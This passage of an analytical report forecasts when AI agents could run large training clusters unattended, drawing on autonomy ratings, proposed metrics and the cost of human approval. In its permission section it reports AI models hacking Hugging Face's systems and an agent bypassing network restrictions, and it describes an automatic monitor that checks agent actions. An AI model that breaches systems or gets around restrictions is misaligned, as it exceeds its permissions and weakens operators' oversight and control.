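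These ratings suggest that the daily work on a cluster will be automated early, since it scored well above research design. Designing the training software scored much closer to the research tasks. But the contributors were judging their own system, and the scale measures independence rather than the quality of the work.

The model was also small, at 7.4 billion parameters. Its main pre-training run took about 90,000 GPU-hours, estimated from the speed the team reports and the usual six operations per parameter per token. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run of that size would have about two unexpected interruptions. The team ran many other jobs, but the main run can't have given it much experience with the failures that are routine on thousands of GPUs.

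### Forecasts and better measurements

Most public forecasts are about AI research as a whole. Chan and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Both men lead companies trying to build such a system, and neither forecast covers when an agent could run a large training job alone.

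Chan and colleagues expect that AI could help monitor and troubleshoot training runs, but say that data on how well it does so is still limited. They warn that a single task that still needs people can hold back research even when AI does nearly everything else. If that task were deciding what to do about a failing run, a general measure such as the 26% could rise for years without showing that the bottleneck remained.

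Their paper proposes 14 metrics, and four of them could fill part of this gap:

| Metric | What it could show about large runs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on high-stakes decisions | whether AI proposed or recommended launching or enlarging a run | answers are subjective |
| Time tracking | how long engineers spend running and monitoring experiments | time can shift for unrelated reasons |
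| Review of defects in AI's work | mistakes in how AI monitored a run | some mistakes stay hidden |
| Permission list | which actions AI may take without approval | practice may differ from the written rules |

Companies would have to report infrastructure results separately. They may not want to, since Chan and colleagues expect several of these metrics to be commercially sensitive.

### Permission and ability

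The published scales mix an agent's ability with its permission to act, though an agent may be able to repair a cluster without being allowed to, or the reverse. On *ZGCM-1*'s scale, an agent that needs approval for important decisions is at level 3 by definition. Likewise, a company that supervises all its agents would report no work at AL5, however skilled the agents were.

Permission to run AI agents became a more serious limit in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after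 agent bypasses internet curbs*. A pause like this would also stop an agent that operates a cluster, because it is a model using tools. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Restricting agents' access affects cluster work more than most programming. An agent can write code in an isolated folder, but to run a cluster unattended it needs credentials for thousands of machines and often access to other teams' systems, which are the permissions a cautious company would withdraw first.

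Monitoring is one way to grant agents some of these permissions safely. At Anthropic, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to a training run, but a monitor designed to catch dangerous behavior may not flag a rollback that is permitted but unwise.

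Waiting for a person to approve a repair limits how much an agent can speed up recovery. Suppose a hung job needs 60 minutes of diagnosis, 20 minutes of waiting for the right engineer to approve the repair, and 10 minutes to restart. An agent that diagnoses ten times as fast cuts the total from 90 minutes to 36, so recovery is only 2.5 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar effect in programming at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint.

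On 16,384 GPUs, the 20-minute wait for approval wastes about 5,500 GPU-hours. Evicting one healthy machine wastes only 192 by the earlier estimate, so requiring approval for each eviction would waste more GPU time than it saves. A bad decision that loses a day of training wastes 393,000 GPU-hours. If the engineer catches every such mistake, requiring approval saves GPU time overall if the agent would otherwise make one in more than 1.4% of its decisions. Operators therefore have good reason to let agents evict machines long before letting them make changes that could harm the model.

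### A forecast for each task

| Task | Likely timing | Main evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe tuning | early, already under way | ATTUNE's gains on public recipes | faster settings can harm learning |
| First diagnosis | early, as advice to an engineer | AMD's case studies, *ZGCM-1*'s ratings | no published accuracy on real incidents |
| Automatic restart | already automated, mostly by ordinary programs | ByteDance's and Meta's recovery systems | a restart can hide the cause |
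| Mid-run judgement | late | very little | few cases, and nobody sees the alternative outcome |
| Design for new hardware | kernels early, whole systems later | recent kernel benchmarks | no logs or proven recipes for a new machine |

Companies could already publish the evidence that would most affect the forecast for first diagnosis. If an operator showed that an agent usually named the right cause in a random sample of real incidents, unattended diagnosis would look close. Whether to let the agent act on its diagnosis would still depend on the cost of the action.

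The best available evidence on judgement during a run comes from a different kind of work, the six-day research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set for agents. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes.

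To avoid similar errors, an engineer with a failing run has to recognize that the current approach isn't working and judge how much time and computing a better one is worth. The comparison is loose, because writing a paper is more open-ended than choosing between a few ways to continue a run. Newer models may also do better. If agents did well on small runs that testers had copied at the moment of a loss spike, that would be a reason to expect this work to be automated sooner.

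Agents lose some of their advantages on new hardware, because there are no past incidents to learn from and no public recipe to improve. Kernels are the exception, because an agent can test them on the first available chip. In one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's kernels for NVIDIA's B200 were already faster on average than the experts' versions. How to split a model across thousands of new chips is harder to test early, because the full cluster may not exist yet. None of *ZGCM-1*'s contributors rated kernel design at level 5, where AI would find opportunities to design kernels and hardware together.
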